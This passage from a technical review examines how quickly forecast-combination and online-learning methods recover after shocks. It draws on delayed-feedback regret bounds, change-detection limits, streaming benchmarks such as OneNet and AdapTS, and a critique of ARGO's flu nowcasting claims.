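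That figure overstates how much delay hurts accuracy, because the impossible version leaks values the model is supposed to forecast. At a horizon of 24, the one-step-old outcome contains 23 of the 24 values. The gap also varied widely across datasets, from 1% to 185% for PatchTST, a leading forecasting model. OneNet, the system with two sets of weights, did best with leaked outcomes but was the worst of the three models on two datasets when outcomes came late.

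Zhao and Shen's method, PROCEED, adjusts the model before the outcome arrives. It compares the current inputs with those from the latest example whose outcome is fully known, then converts the difference into parameter changes using relations learned from shuffled historical data. This reduced average error by 21.9%. *Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) refined the comparison and achieved a lower mean squared error than PROCEED in 44 of 45 tests. Both methods use the newest values of the series as inputs, so they shorten the delay caused by the forecast horizon but not the delay in publishing data. They also rely on the new change resembling changes in the training data, and a change caused by a pandemic may not.

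### The added loss from delayed feedback

Theorists measure the harm from delayed data by how much it increases regret. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay multiplies regret when losses can follow any pattern, including the most harmful one, but only adds to it when losses come from a fixed random process. A series with one abrupt shock lies between these cases.

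For arbitrary losses, the best achievable regret over *T* rounds grows as

√[(*D* + 1)*T*]

where *D* is the number of earlier forecasts whose errors are still unknown when the forecaster makes a new one. In the example above, *D* is 5, so the bound is √6, or about 2.4, times as large as it would be if each error arrived before the next forecast.

The formula follows if *D* + 1 separate learners take turns, so that each one's last error is available before its next turn. Each learner handles *T*/(*D* + 1) rounds and has regret of order √[*T*/(*D* + 1)], so the total regret is of order √[(*D* + 1)*T*]. However, each learner uses only a fraction of the data. With 26 forecasts a year and *D* = 3, each would have six or seven errors a year to learn from.

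In *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay*, Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues (2021) achieved the same rate with a single learner that uses every error. They tested their algorithms on temperature and precipitation forecasts for the western United States, combining six models that issued forecasts twice a month. At any time, two or three forecasts were still awaiting their outcomes. From 2011 to 2020, their best algorithm had a lower average error than the best single model in three of four tasks, by 0.3% to 1.4%. In the fourth, temperature five to six weeks ahead, its error was 1.5% higher. On that task, the single learner had a slightly lower error than learners taking turns (2.303 against 2.315). These ten-year averages show that a forecaster can learn useful weights from late feedback, but they don't measure recovery from a shock.

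The algorithms also accept hints, which are guesses at losses that have not yet arrived. Accurate hints reduce the penalty for delay, and poor ones leave the worst-case rate unchanged. As the default hint, Flaspohler and colleagues used the most recent known loss gradient, which indicates the direction in which the weights should move. This is sensible in calm periods, but just after a shock that gradient dates from before the shock, so the hint supports the old weights.

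These bounds compare the learner with one fixed set of weights. Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization*, let the comparator's weights move over time, as tracking regret does. If *P* is the total distance those weights travel and *d* is the number of rounds until feedback (1 means no delay), regret grows as

√[*dT*(*P* + 1)]

and they proved that no algorithm has a better worst-case rate. Moving all the weight from one forecast to another is a distance of √2. With feedback after six rounds, the bound is then about 3.8 times its value with fixed weights and no delay, ignoring constants. A shock and a delay thus multiply each other's effect on this bound, which again limits only the total loss.

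Late feedback also makes large steps risky. Suppose the true coefficient jumps from 0 to 1, the predictor equals 1 every week, and the forecaster adds half of each newly known error to the coefficient. If errors arrive six weeks late, the forecasts for weeks 0 to 5 all miss by 1. From week 6 to week 11, the forecaster adds six corrections of 0.5 and raises the coefficient to 3, three times its true value. *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (2026) treats late feedback as a penalty on moving the weights. The penalty rises with the number of missing observations and falls as feedback becomes prompt, which allows faster adaptation. A forecaster can also prevent the overshoot by recalculating old errors with the current coefficient, as a refitted regression does.

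### Figures that change after publication

Early figures that are later revised can push the weights in the wrong direction. Suppose a forecast based on past data puts the ILI rate at 3.1% and one based on searches puts it at 3.5%. CDC first publishes 3.0% and later revises the figure to 3.6%. On the first figure, the history forecast misses by 0.1 points and the search forecast by 0.5. On the revised figure, the errors are reversed. With exponential weights, squared error and a learning rate of 1, the first figure would move equal weights to 56% for the history forecast and 44% for the search forecast. The revised figure would give 44% to history and 56% to searches.

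This mistake can be systematic. If late reports usually raise the figures, last week's rate is too low when the forecaster uses it, and so is this week's first figure. The history forecast then agrees with the first figure partly because both rely on incomplete reports. The forecaster can wait another *r* weeks for better data, which avoids the problem but lengthens the wait to *h* + *d* + *r*, or use the first figures at once and recalculate the weights after each revision.

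*Back2Future* (2021), a study of COVID-19 forecasting, found substantial revisions in external digital signals as well as in official figures. If a signal's first value is typically 20% below its final one, a forecaster who fits the coefficient to final values but applies it to a first value will typically understate the signal's contribution by 20%. *Back2Future* addresses this by modelling the revisions of predictors and targets together.

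Data revisions can also make recovery look too fast when a past shock is replayed, because the history terms start from figures closer to the truth than those forecasters had at the time. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) examined a similar problem in a Google model that its developers had tested on past data using revised figures. The paper sorted the forecasts into five groups by how much the most recent figure was later revised. The model's advantage over CDC's ensemble, which had only the figures available at the time, was concentrated in the groups with large revisions.

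The remedy is to keep every published version of the data. The survey *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) describes replays that give the model only the version available on each date, then measure its error against the final figures. *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani, 2021) did this for 243 days and 250 US states and counties, with a model that combined past infection estimates and five external signals. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected live forecasts, has the same issue with revised data.

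### How soon a forecaster can detect a shift

Some forecasters leave the weights alone until a monitor signals a break, then reset them. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden derived a limit on how quickly any monitor can do this, which Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain in a review of his work. If false alarms are on average γ weeks apart, the shortest possible average delay, in the worst case, is roughly

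ln γ / *I*

where *I* is the information per observation. It is the average logarithm of how much more probable an observation is under the new conditions than under the old. For normally distributed errors whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, *I* is δ²/2. Doubling the shift therefore cuts the delay to a quarter.

With one false alarm per 104 weeks, ln γ is 4.64. A shift of one standard deviation provides 0.5 units of information a week, so detection takes about nine weeks. A shift of three standard deviations provides 4.5 units a week, which cuts detection time to about one week.

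The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare, and once in 104 weeks isn't rare enough. Better figures come from the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a monitor that the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Each week it adds the evidence for a shift to a running total, resets the total to zero if it turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky note, George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no monitor with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay, so the CUSUM's delay is the true limit. *XCHART Statement*, a SAS documentation page, gives the CUSUM's average delays at many settings. The last column below interpolates between them for one false alarm per 104 weeks.

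| Shift (standard deviations) | Information per week | Delay by the formula (weeks) | Average CUSUM delay (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 37 | about 15 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9.3 | about 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3 | about 2.3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.0 | about 1.3 |

A one-standard-deviation shift thus takes about six weeks to detect, rather than nine. The formula is better at predicting how much longer detection takes when false alarms are made rarer. In the SAS tables, increasing the average gap between false alarms from 118 to 335 periods adds 2.0 periods to the detection delay for such a shift, while the formula predicts 2.1.

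These delays assume that the forecaster knows the size of the shift in advance. The CUSUM subtracts an allowance from each observation, and the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) give half the expected shift as the best allowance. If the forecaster prepares for a shift of three standard deviations and the actual shift is only one, detection takes about ten weeks instead of six.

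The classical result also assumes independent observations and a single, permanent change between two known distributions. Forecast errors rarely meet these conditions. For example, the errors of forecasts made four weeks ahead overlap in time, so consecutive errors tend to be similar. If the correlation between one week's error and the next is 0.5 and fades geometrically, each new week in the long run provides a third as much information about a shift in the mean as it would if the errors were independent, and the formula's delay triples.

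Tze Leung Lai extended the bound to dependent data in 1998. But *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) questions whether his results hold for a signal that keeps growing after the change, as an outbreak does. Detection should get easier each week as the signal grows, so a bound based on the size of the initial shift could be too pessimistic.

Detection time adds to the wait for data. If errors arrive six weeks late, a monitor that needs about six of them will signal the shift about 11 weeks after the first forecast made under the new conditions. Monitoring the errors of shorter-range forecasts would give an earlier warning. A rule that adjusts the weights slightly every week works without detecting a break, so the bound does not apply to it directly, but it still involves a trade-off between speed and noise.

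### Predictors that rise together

Even a clear error may leave the right weights uncertain. During an ordinary flu season, last week's ILI rate and the search signal rise and fall together, so many combinations of weights give almost the same forecast. If both predictors are 2 points above their means, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 both give a forecast 2 points above the mean rate.

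Suppose both predictors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of *r*, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. After *n* weeks of least squares, the standard error of each weight is approximately

σ / √[*n*(1 − *r*²)]

With *n* = 20 and σ = 0.5, the standard error of each weight is 0.11 if the predictors are uncorrelated and 0.56 if their correlation is 0.98. If both true weights are 0.5, each estimate will usually lie between 0.28 and 0.72 in the uncorrelated case and between −0.6 and 1.6 in the correlated case. The standard error of the sum of the two weights is only 0.11 at a correlation of 0.98, because an overestimate of one weight offsets an underestimate of the other.

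The forecast depends mostly on that sum, so it is about equally good in both cases. Uncertainty about the weights adds about 2σ²/*n* to the expected squared error, or 10% of the noise variance, whatever the correlation. A forecast can therefore recover long before its weights settle.

Suppose a shock changes the true weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 on last week's rate and 0.1 on searches. While the predictors still move together, with a correlation of 0.98, keeping the old weights raises the average squared error by only 0.0064. That is less than 3% of the noise variance, so an ordinary week gives little evidence of the change. The forecaster learns the new weights mainly from weeks in which the old ones cause large errors. For example, if last week's rate is 2 points above its mean and the search signal is at its mean, the old weights predict a rise of 1.0 and the new ones a rise of 1.8.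 The squared difference is 0.64, so this one week provides as much information about the change as 100 ordinary weeks.

Finished forecasts have a similar problem. Lee and Seregina (2023), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, observe that professional forecasters of euro-area growth use the same public information and tend to be too high or too low together. Suppose two forecasts share an error with a variance of 4, and each also has an independent error with a variance of 1. The weights add up to one, so no split removes the shared error. Equal weights give a combined variance of 4.5, and a 90:10 split gives 4.82, which is only 7% higher. Such a small difference makes the best weights hard to learn.

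Lee and Seregina separate the errors forecasters share from their individual errors and let the weights differ between regimes. Their method outperformed equal weights on data from the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. But it deals with breaks that have already happened, so it can't help until data from the new regime are available.

### Conditions for fast recovery

Reweighting can restore accuracy quickly after a shock if these conditions hold:

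- The wait for errors, *h* + *d*, is shorter than the recovery time the forecaster wants. Recovery within a week through new weights is possible only for a nowcast whose official figure appears within a week.
- Revisions are smaller than the differences between the competing forecasts, and the forecaster fits the weights to the kind of data available in real time.
- The shock is large compared with ordinary errors. At one false alarm every two years, a shift of three standard deviations is detectable from one or two errors, but a shift of one standard deviation takes about six.
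- The new pattern lasts longer than the wait and the detection time combined. If a disturbance ends after four weeks and its first error arrives in week 6, reweighting adapts the forecast to conditions that no longer exist.
- The predictors move apart, and at least one of them still carries usable information about the target.

For a nowcast, the surge in flu searches in the winter of 2012–13 came close to meeting all of these conditions, because the search signal moved far from the ILI rate, which CDC published within about a week. The spring of 2009 was less favourable because the figures arrived more slowly and the search signal stayed low.

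## Tests on simulated breaks and streaming benchmarks

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the date and size of the break and can repeat the experiment thousands of times. In real data, nobody knows exactly when the relation between predictors and outcome changed, or how accurate the best forecast could have been afterwards. The researcher can also separate the effect of reweighting from that of level correction by running the same simulated series twice, once with the weights frozen at the break. Any later difference in error comes from reweighting. But simulated figures usually arrive on time and never need revision, so a simulated recovery doesn't include the wait for official data.

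### Estimated weights against the simple average

Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, simulated series of 150 observations whose dynamics changed twice. The first 50 values depended on the four values before them, the next 50 on the previous two, and the last 50 on only the previous one, plus noise. The forecasts came from six autoregressions that used between one and six past values and no external signal.

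The study compared a simple average of the six forecasts with three ways of estimating weights. Linear regression of the outcome on the forecasts is meant to find the best possible combination. The Bates–Granger method, in the version used here, gives more weight to forecasts with small past errors and ignores correlations between them. AFTER, a form of exponential weighting, is designed only to match the best single forecast. The table gives each method's squared error over the last 100 observations, divided by that of the simple average, with standard errors in parentheses.

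| Data used to estimate the weights | Regression | Bates–Granger | AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past observations | 1.026 (0.011) | 1.005 (0.003) | 1.047 (0.010) |
| Last 40 observations | 1.060 (0.033) | 0.992 (0.002) | 0.991 (0.009) |
| Last 20 observations | 1.64 (0.42) | 0.980 (0.003) | 0.952 (0.007) |

Every method did worse than equal weights when it used all past data. A 20-observation window moved AFTER from 4.7% worse than equal weights to 4.8% better, but made regression 64% worse. The large standard error suggests that a few runs with huge errors account for much of the 64%. Regression had only about three observations per coefficient, close to the minimum that Pesaran and Timmermann recommend.

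Theory helps to explain why the short window suited AFTER. With *K* forecasts and *T* observations, the unavoidable extra error in trying to match the best single forecast is of order (log *K*)/*T*. Trying to match the best weighted average adds error of order *K* log(1 + *T*/*K*)/*T* when *T* exceeds *K*². For six forecasts and 40 observations, this is about seven times as much, ignoring constants.

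So a short window can help after a break if the weighting rule is cautious, but the gain was only 2% to 5%. The averages also cover 100 observations and both breaks, so we can't tell from them how soon the gain began. The size of the breaks is another problem. Qian and colleagues drew the coefficients at random between 0 and 1, and a series with positive coefficients is stable only if they sum to less than 1. With four coefficients, that happens in one draw out of 24. Taken literally, the design makes most runs start with explosive growth, so the change at observation 50 varies enormously from run to run.

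### Correcting an average by its latest error

Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, reported the periods just after a break separately. Their method keeps the weights equal and adds part of the latest error to the next forecast:

corrected forecast = average of the forecasts + γ × latest error of that average

If the average was 2 points too low last time and γ is 0.5, the forecaster raises the next forecast by 1 point. This correction works when errors persist. In the airline data that Bates and Granger used in 1969, the two original forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188. Averaging them reduced the mean squared error to 150, and the correction reduced it further to 103.

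The correction changes the mean squared error by a factor of

1 − 2γ*r* + γ²

where *r* is the correlation between one error of the average and the next. With γ = 0.5, the correction helps whenever *r* is above 0.25. If errors don't persist at all, it adds 25% to the squared error.

Liu and Vasnev simulated two forecasts over 120 periods, 5,000 times. Each forecast's error was a fraction ρ of its previous error plus new noise, and ρ changed after period 60. They compared a fixed γ of 0.5 with a γ re-estimated every period from all past errors, including those from before the break. The table gives squared error relative to the uncorrected average, so values below 1 mean the correction reduced the error.

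| Change in ρ for the two forecasts | First 12 periods, γ = 0.5 | First 12 periods, γ estimated | Remaining 48, γ = 0.5 | Remaining 48, γ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Falls from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Falls for one forecast, from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

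When persistence rose, the estimated γ cut the error by 21% in the first 12 periods and by 40% afterwards. That is still less than the cut of about 53% that the formula implies for the best possible γ once the new regime had settled. When persistence fell, the estimated correction made the forecast 35% worse at first and 19% worse later.

The simulation settings explain the slow adjustment. The correlation *r* is about 0.73 in the persistent regime and 0.15 in the other. Ignoring sampling error, the estimated γ moves about 27% of the way to its new value in the 12 periods after persistence rises, but only about 10% after it falls, because errors are larger when they persist and so affect the estimate more. By period 120 the estimate is about 0.54 in both cases. The fixed γ did better after every break partly because 0.5 lies between the ideal values for the two regimes.

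An average over the whole series would have hidden the failure. When persistence fell, the fixed correction reduced the error by 27% over all 120 periods but increased it by 11% after the break.

This experiment measures how fast a forecaster can learn one correction coefficient. The weights on the two forecasts never change, and neither forecast develops a lasting bias. The experiment therefore gives only indirect evidence of how quickly a forecaster could shift weight from an external signal to past values.

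### Discounting data from before a break

A forecaster who has located a break can still make partial use of the older data. Lee and Seregina's method separates the errors that forecasters share from their individual errors. When estimating the shared part, it gives observations from before the break a fraction γ, between 0 and 1, of the weight of later ones. The forecaster chooses γ by testing how well each value fits held-out data from after the break. For the individual errors, a penalty pulls the estimates for the two regimes towards each other. A strong penalty makes them nearly equal, and a penalty of zero leaves the regimes to be estimated separately.

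Lee and Seregina simulated a break that made the effects of past shocks on the target fade more slowly. They combined 24 forecasting models, which used up to two factors extracted from 100 predictors and up to seven past values of the target. Over 100 runs, the combined forecast had a lower squared error when the method allowed for the break.

However, the break lay in the middle of the first estimation window, so the forecaster had already observed the new regime for a sixth of the whole series before making any test forecast. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how fast the forecast responds to a new break. Lee and Seregina also note that breaks near the end of a sample are hard to detect, and a forecaster in the middle of a shock always faces that situation.

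Their results on the European Central Bank's survey suggest that allowing for breaks can also make forecasts worse. The version with separate regimes was among the best methods for output growth and inflation, which had strong breaks after the financial crisis and during the pandemic. For unemployment, which had no strong break, the single-regime version did better.

All three experiments changed the dynamics of a series or the behaviour of forecast errors. None included a jump in an external signal, or a jump in the target that the signal missed. Such simulations can rank updating rules under stated conditions, and they can show that a rule recovers slowly even when data are prompt and clean. They can't show how often real shocks resemble the simulated ones. During an epidemic, the disease, people's searches and their use of doctors may all change in the same week, but a simulation includes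 only the changes its designer thought of.

### OneNet's models and weights

In streaming benchmarks, researchers feed a model recorded data one step at a time. The data contain real changes, but nobody has marked their dates, so researchers usually measure the average error over the whole stream.

OneNet, a system by Zhang and colleagues, combines two neural networks. One forecasts each series from its own past, and the other also uses links between series. For each variable, OneNet adds fast weights from the latest round to slow exponential weights, then rescales the results so that the two networks' weights sum to one.

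Each forecasting network learns from its own error, not the combination's. If both learned from the combination's error, a network with a share near zero would barely learn, and it would be out of date when conditions changed in its favour.

The benchmark had four datasets: two of electricity transformer measurements, one of weather records, and one of electricity use by 321 clients. The models trained on the first quarter of each dataset and forecast the rest 1, 24 and 48 steps ahead, which gave 12 tests. OneNet's mean squared error averaged 0.747, 53% below the 1.594 of FSNet, the previous leading method for updating a neural forecaster as new data arrive.

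Zhang and colleagues also combined the same two networks in simpler ways. The table gives the averages for all 12 tests and for two subsets.

| Method | All 12 tests | 9 tests without the client data | 4 one-step tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSNet alone | 1.594 | 0.322 | 0.964 |
| Equal weights | 0.918 | 0.268 | 0.770 |
| Slow exponential weights | 0.797 | 0.282 | 0.791 |
| Fast weights | 0.778 | 0.286 | 0.770 |
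| OneNet (slow and fast weights) | 0.747 | 0.260 | 0.742 |

Averaging the two networks equally, with no learned weights, accounted for 80% of the improvement from FSNet to OneNet. Exponential weights added 14%, and the fast weights added the remaining 6%.

The client data also dominate the overall average because their errors are much larger. Without them, slow or fast weights used alone did worse than equal weights, and OneNet did only 3% better. The gain on the client data may not come from quick adaptation either. Zhang and colleagues found that networks that model links between series tend to overfit when there are many series, so a rule that steadily favoured the network that does not model these links could have done well without recovering from any sudden change.

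### Fast and slow weights for a fixed model

A foundation model for forecasting is a large network, trained on many datasets, that can forecast a new series without further training. Such models usually stay fixed in use because retraining is expensive. Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, left the model unchanged and averaged its forecast with that of a small linear model, which they refitted every 200 steps. Their system, AdapTS, sets the shares with three exponential weighters:

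- The slow weighter uses every past loss.
- The fast weighter uses only the losses from the last five updates.
- The merge weighter divides influence between the slow and fast weights according to how well each would have forecast.

Suppose the linear model's loss is lower by 0.1 in each of 50 updates and higher by 0.1 afterwards. With AdapTS's learning rate of 0.5, the slow weighter gives the linear model 92% of the weight before the change and takes another 50 updates, or 10,000 steps, to return to equal weights. The fast weighter passes equal weights at the third update, which is 600 steps, or 25 days of hourly data. But it gives the linear model only 56% before the change and no less than 44% afterwards, so it recovers quickly partly because it never moves far from equal weights. The merge weighter can slow the response again because it also adds up all past losses.

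AdapTS reduced forecast error in all 129 tests, which covered five foundation models, nine datasets and horizons of 30, 96 and 336 steps. The reductions ranged from 0.1% to 52%. They averaged about 4% for TTM, a compact model, and more than 10% for VisionTS, a model trained on images.

These figures include the gains from both adding a linear model and weighting it well. Lee and colleagues report that equal weights performed poorly and that combining slow and fast weights worked better than using either alone. The weights thus seem to matter more here than in OneNet, perhaps because the linear model starts with no training data. In one hourly dataset, its share rose in most series as it accumulated data. Some of the gain therefore came from following the linear model's gradual improvement, although in one series the weights also moved quickly after a shift.

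On the transformer data, changing the weights with AdapTS was also faster and more accurate on average than retraining TTM at every update. Retraining took 912 seconds per update on two processors, compared with 0.38 seconds for AdapTS, and the average errors were 1.746 and 1.673. Retraining TTM only once, after 2,000 steps, increased its error in all 12 tests, so a single adjustment to recent conditions can make forecasts persistently worse if conditions change again.

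### Outcomes that arrived too early

In OneNet's main tests, as in the impossible version of Zhao and Shen's comparison, the models received each complete outcome after one step, even at a horizon of 48 steps. Using data that a real forecaster could not yet have is called information leakage.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the problem and repeated the tests with delayed outcomes. OneNet's average error rose from 0.747 to 1.883, and FSNet's rose from 1.594 to 4.919. OneNet's error was therefore 62% lower than FSNet's, compared with 53% lower in the original tests.

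PatchTST had a lower average error (1.619) than OneNet with delayed outcomes, even though it was not updated after its initial training. OneNet did better in eight of the 12 tests, but it did worse in all three on the client data and in the 48-step test on hourly transformer data, where errors were large. The choice between them would depend on the data and on how much large errors matter to the forecaster.

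The delayed tests may also understate OneNet's performance. The models updated only once per horizon, so at a 48-step horizon they learned later and 48 times less often. A real forecaster could update at every step with the newest complete outcome. Zhao and Shen updated their models this way, and OneNet still lost its lead.

The delayed tests included neither equal nor exponential weights, so they don't isolate what the fast weights contributed. The four one-step tests do, and nothing can leak in them because each outcome is complete before the next forecast. OneNet's average error in these tests was 3.6% lower than with equal weights, while exponential weights alone gave an error 2.7% higher than equal weights. Almost all of OneNet's gain came from the client data, and on the other three datasets it was 0.8%. Fast weighting may help more at longer horizons, but the leaked results are not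 good evidence for that.

It is unclear from the published description of AdapTS whether the weighter scores only completed forecasts. At a horizon of 336 steps, no forecast from the latest 200 steps is complete, so scoring them would leak future data. At 30 steps, leaked values could overlap with fewer than 30 of the 200 forecasts after each update. AdapTS reduced the error in every 30-step test, so leakage is unlikely to explain most of its benefit.

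Li and colleagues describe two newer methods that try to learn quickly without using future data. Both combine fast and slow learning, as OneNet does. DSOF trains its slow part on complete outcomes. Its fast part uses temporal-difference learning, which adjusts an earlier forecast towards a later one instead of waiting for the outcome. Act-Now learns immediately from the part of the outcome that has arrived and fills in the rest with provisional values. Just after a shock, however, the later forecasts and provisional values come from a model that has barely adapted. One week into a four-week forecast, only one of the four weekly values has been observed, so only that value can contain new evidence about the shock.

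## ARGO and the claim of recovery within a week

In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) tested their model retrospectively on real US flu data from March 2009 to July 2015. ARGO (AutoRegression with GOogle search data) combines past rates of influenza-like illness with current Google searches and re-estimates all its weights every week. They report that ARGO underestimated the H1N1 outbreak at its start in 2009 but corrected itself a week later, and that it recovered faster than other search-based models from the surge in flu searches in 2012–13. They attribute both recoveries to changes in the weights.

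### The model

ARGO is a much larger version of the two-input forecast, with 52 history terms and 100 external signals:

logit(*p*(*t*)) = μ + Σ α(*j*) × logit(*p*(*t* − *j*)) + Σ β(*i*) × log(*X*(*i*, *t*)) + error

Here *p*(*t*) is the ILI rate in week *t* as a proportion, the lag *j* runs from 1 to 52 weeks, and *X*(*i*, *t*) is the volume of search term *i* on a scale from 0 to 100. The lags from the most recent weeks reflect the current level of flu, and those from half a year and a year ago reflect the seasonal pattern.

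Yang and colleagues take logarithms of search volumes because the volumes tend to grow exponentially near a peak. They first add 0.5, so that a volume of zero has a logarithm. At low ILI rates, the logit of the rate is close to its logarithm, so the search coefficients describe proportional changes. With a coefficient of 0.1, for example, doubling the searches raises the estimated rate by about 7%.

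The search terms came from Google Correlate, which found the terms whose search volume best matched a given series. For the 2009 outbreak, the researchers used a list based on ILI rates up to 28 March 2009. It included "basketball standings" and "march vacation", whose search volume follows the time of year rather than the spread of flu. But ARGO often gave such terms a weight of zero. For all estimates after 22 May 2010, the researchers used a second list, based on data that included the pandemic.

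The form of the equation follows from assuming that this week's flu depends on past flu and that searches depend only on this week's flu. With a single search term, the best estimate is a weighted average of the value predicted from past flu and the value inferred from searches. The weights depend on the error variances of the two values, as they do when combining two forecasts. The ideal weighting therefore shifts away from past flu if an outbreak makes it a worse guide, and away from searches if news coverage distorts them.

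A shock can therefore justify changing the weights. But ARGO treats these variances as constant, and it can change its weights only by refitting on data that still come mostly from before the shock.

### Why about 14 search terms survive

ARGO has 153 coefficients, including the constant, and estimates them from a rolling window of 104 weeks. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution when the coefficients outnumber the observations. ARGO instead minimises

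Σ (error)² + λ × (Σ |α(*j*)| + Σ |β(*i*)|)

The second part is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the absolute size of each coefficient. With a single predictor *x*, it moves the least-squares estimate towards zero by λ/(2Σ*x*²), or sets it to zero if its absolute value is smaller than that amount. If *x* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the 104 weeks and λ is 20.8, the shift is 0.1, so an estimate of 0.50 becomes 0.40 and one of 0.08 becomes zero.

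ARGO gives a search term a nonzero weight only if the term helps enough to explain what the other predictors leave unexplained. "Flu duration", "how long is the flu" and "how long does the flu last" should rise and fall together, and last week's ILI rate already accounts for much of that common movement. On average, ARGO kept 14 of the 100 terms in any one week. A 2014 model by Santillana, Zhang, Althouse and Ayers, which re-estimated weights on search terms but had no history terms, kept 38. Google Flu Trends used 45.

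ARGO uses the same penalty weight, λ, for history terms and search terms. Yang and colleagues tested alternatives to this penalty on data from January 2007 to March 2009. In that period, ARGO's root mean squared error was 36% lower than a persistence forecast's. With separate penalties for the two groups, the reduction was 34%. With a penalty on squared coefficients, which shrinks weights but does not remove them, the error was 17% higher than the persistence forecast's.

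Weights on similar predictors are hard to estimate precisely, and changes in the penalty can also shift them. The modellers choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the window and testing it on the rest, and they describe the results as noisy with only 104 weeks of data. Some of the weekly change in the weights may therefore come from a new λ rather than from evidence about any predictor.

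### The two episodes

ARGO's estimate was too low for the week ending 2 May 2009, when the H1N1 outbreak began to show in the ILI rate. The history terms pulled the estimate towards the normal level for the season. According to Yang and colleagues, the model corrected itself the following week by shifting some weight from history to searches.

During the signal surge of 2012–13, every search-based model in the comparison missed the peak. ARGO missed it by one week, the 2014 search model by two and Google Flu Trends by about four. Yang and colleagues attribute ARGO's faster recovery to its ability to reweight history terms as well as searches.

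They plot the weekly errors but report averages only for whole periods. The 2009 outbreak period runs for 39 weeks, from 29 March to 27 December, and the 2012–13 season for 33 weeks. The table gives each model's root mean squared error divided by that of the persistence forecast. "Final" means that the models used CDC's revised figures, and "as available" means the figures published by the time of each estimate.

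| Model | 2009, final | 2009, as available | 2012–13, final | 2012–13, as available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.640 | 0.630 | 0.687 | 0.622 |
| Google Flu Trends plus three lags | 0.580 | 0.530 | 1.279 | 1.168 |
| Three lags only | 0.813 | 0.805 | 1.191 | 1.087 |
| 2014 search model | 0.833 | 0.858 | 1.090 | 1.248 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.773 | 0.702 | 4.451 | 4.387 |
| Persistence error (percentage points) | 0.600 | 0.661 | 0.499 | 0.506 |

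ARGO beat persistence in both periods, by 36% and 31% on final data, and still beat it on the figures available at the time. The second comparison is weaker for 2009 than for 2012–13 because CDC's archive of earlier versions covers only week 40 of each year to week 20 of the next, so final figures replaced the missing ones over the summer. This affects up to 19 of the 39 weeks, but not early May, when the reported recovery took place.

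ARGO corrected quickly in May 2009, but its error for the rest of the year was still larger than normal. Over the 39 weeks, its root mean squared error was about 0.38 percentage points, compared with about 0.20 in the winter before the outbreak. The autumn wave explains some of the difference, because errors tend to be larger when rates are high.

### Comparison with simpler models

In 2009, a much simpler model had a lower root mean squared error than ARGO. It regressed the ILI rate on its last three values and the current Google Flu Trends figure, with five coefficients including the constant. Its relative error was 0.580, against ARGO's 0.640, and the gap was wider when the models used the data available at the time. The simpler model also had a slightly lower mean absolute error. ARGO came first only on percentage error, which gives more weight to misses in weeks with little flu.

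This result is weaker evidence against ARGO than it seems. Yang and colleagues warn that the Flu Trends figures for 2009 may come from a version that Google had already trained on those weeks, whereas a forecaster in May 2009 had only the original version. The simple model's success also did not carry over to smaller areas. In *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*, Ning, Yang and Kou (2019) report that a similar combination of Google Flu Trends and past rates had a mean squared error 39% above that of persistence in the US health department's ten regions.

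The bigger problem for the question of reweighting is that Yang and colleagues re-estimated every regression in the table on a two-year window, so all of them were reweighting models. The comparisons therefore show the value of ARGO's predictors and penalty, but they do not isolate the value of changing the weights.

Two results from the 2012–13 season bear indirectly on the claim, and they conflict. The 2014 search model had no history terms, so it could not use last week's flu rate to correct its level. Its error was still 76% lower than that of Google Flu Trends, which was not reweighted during the season. Weekly reweighting is a plausible reason, but the two models also used different search terms, and searches for some terms may have surged less than others.

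The combination of Google Flu Trends and three lags is evidence against the claim. Its error was 28% above that of persistence and 7% above that of the same regression without Google's figures, even though its weekly refit could have cut the weight on the inflated signal to almost nothing. The regional results were worse, with Google Flu Trends raising the mean squared error of a regression on past rates from 0.285 to 0.751. Refitting weekly on two years of data therefore did not protect these models from a large surge in the signal. ARGO may have done better because it could drop individual search terms, whereas the simple model had to keep or drop Google's total.

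Improvement on Google Flu Trends is a poor measure of recovery, as the same season shows. The combination with three lags removed 92% of Google's mean squared error but still did worse than persistence. Kandula and Shaman's correction cut Google's mean squared error across the nation and its ten regions by 80% in 2012–13, from 5.85 to roughly 1.2. Persistence had a mean squared error of 0.32 in the ten regions.

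ARGO's advantage in 2012–13 also depends on the version of the search data. Ning, Hussain and Wang (2024), in *Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking*, reran the model with newly downloaded Google data and a longer list of terms. For 2012–13, ARGO's root mean squared error was 0.455 points against 0.499 for persistence, a reduction of 9% instead of 31%. For 2010–11, the reduction shrank from 40% to 1%. Google recalculates its historical search volumes from time to time, so a later rerun cannot fully reproduce the numbers a forecaster would have seen.

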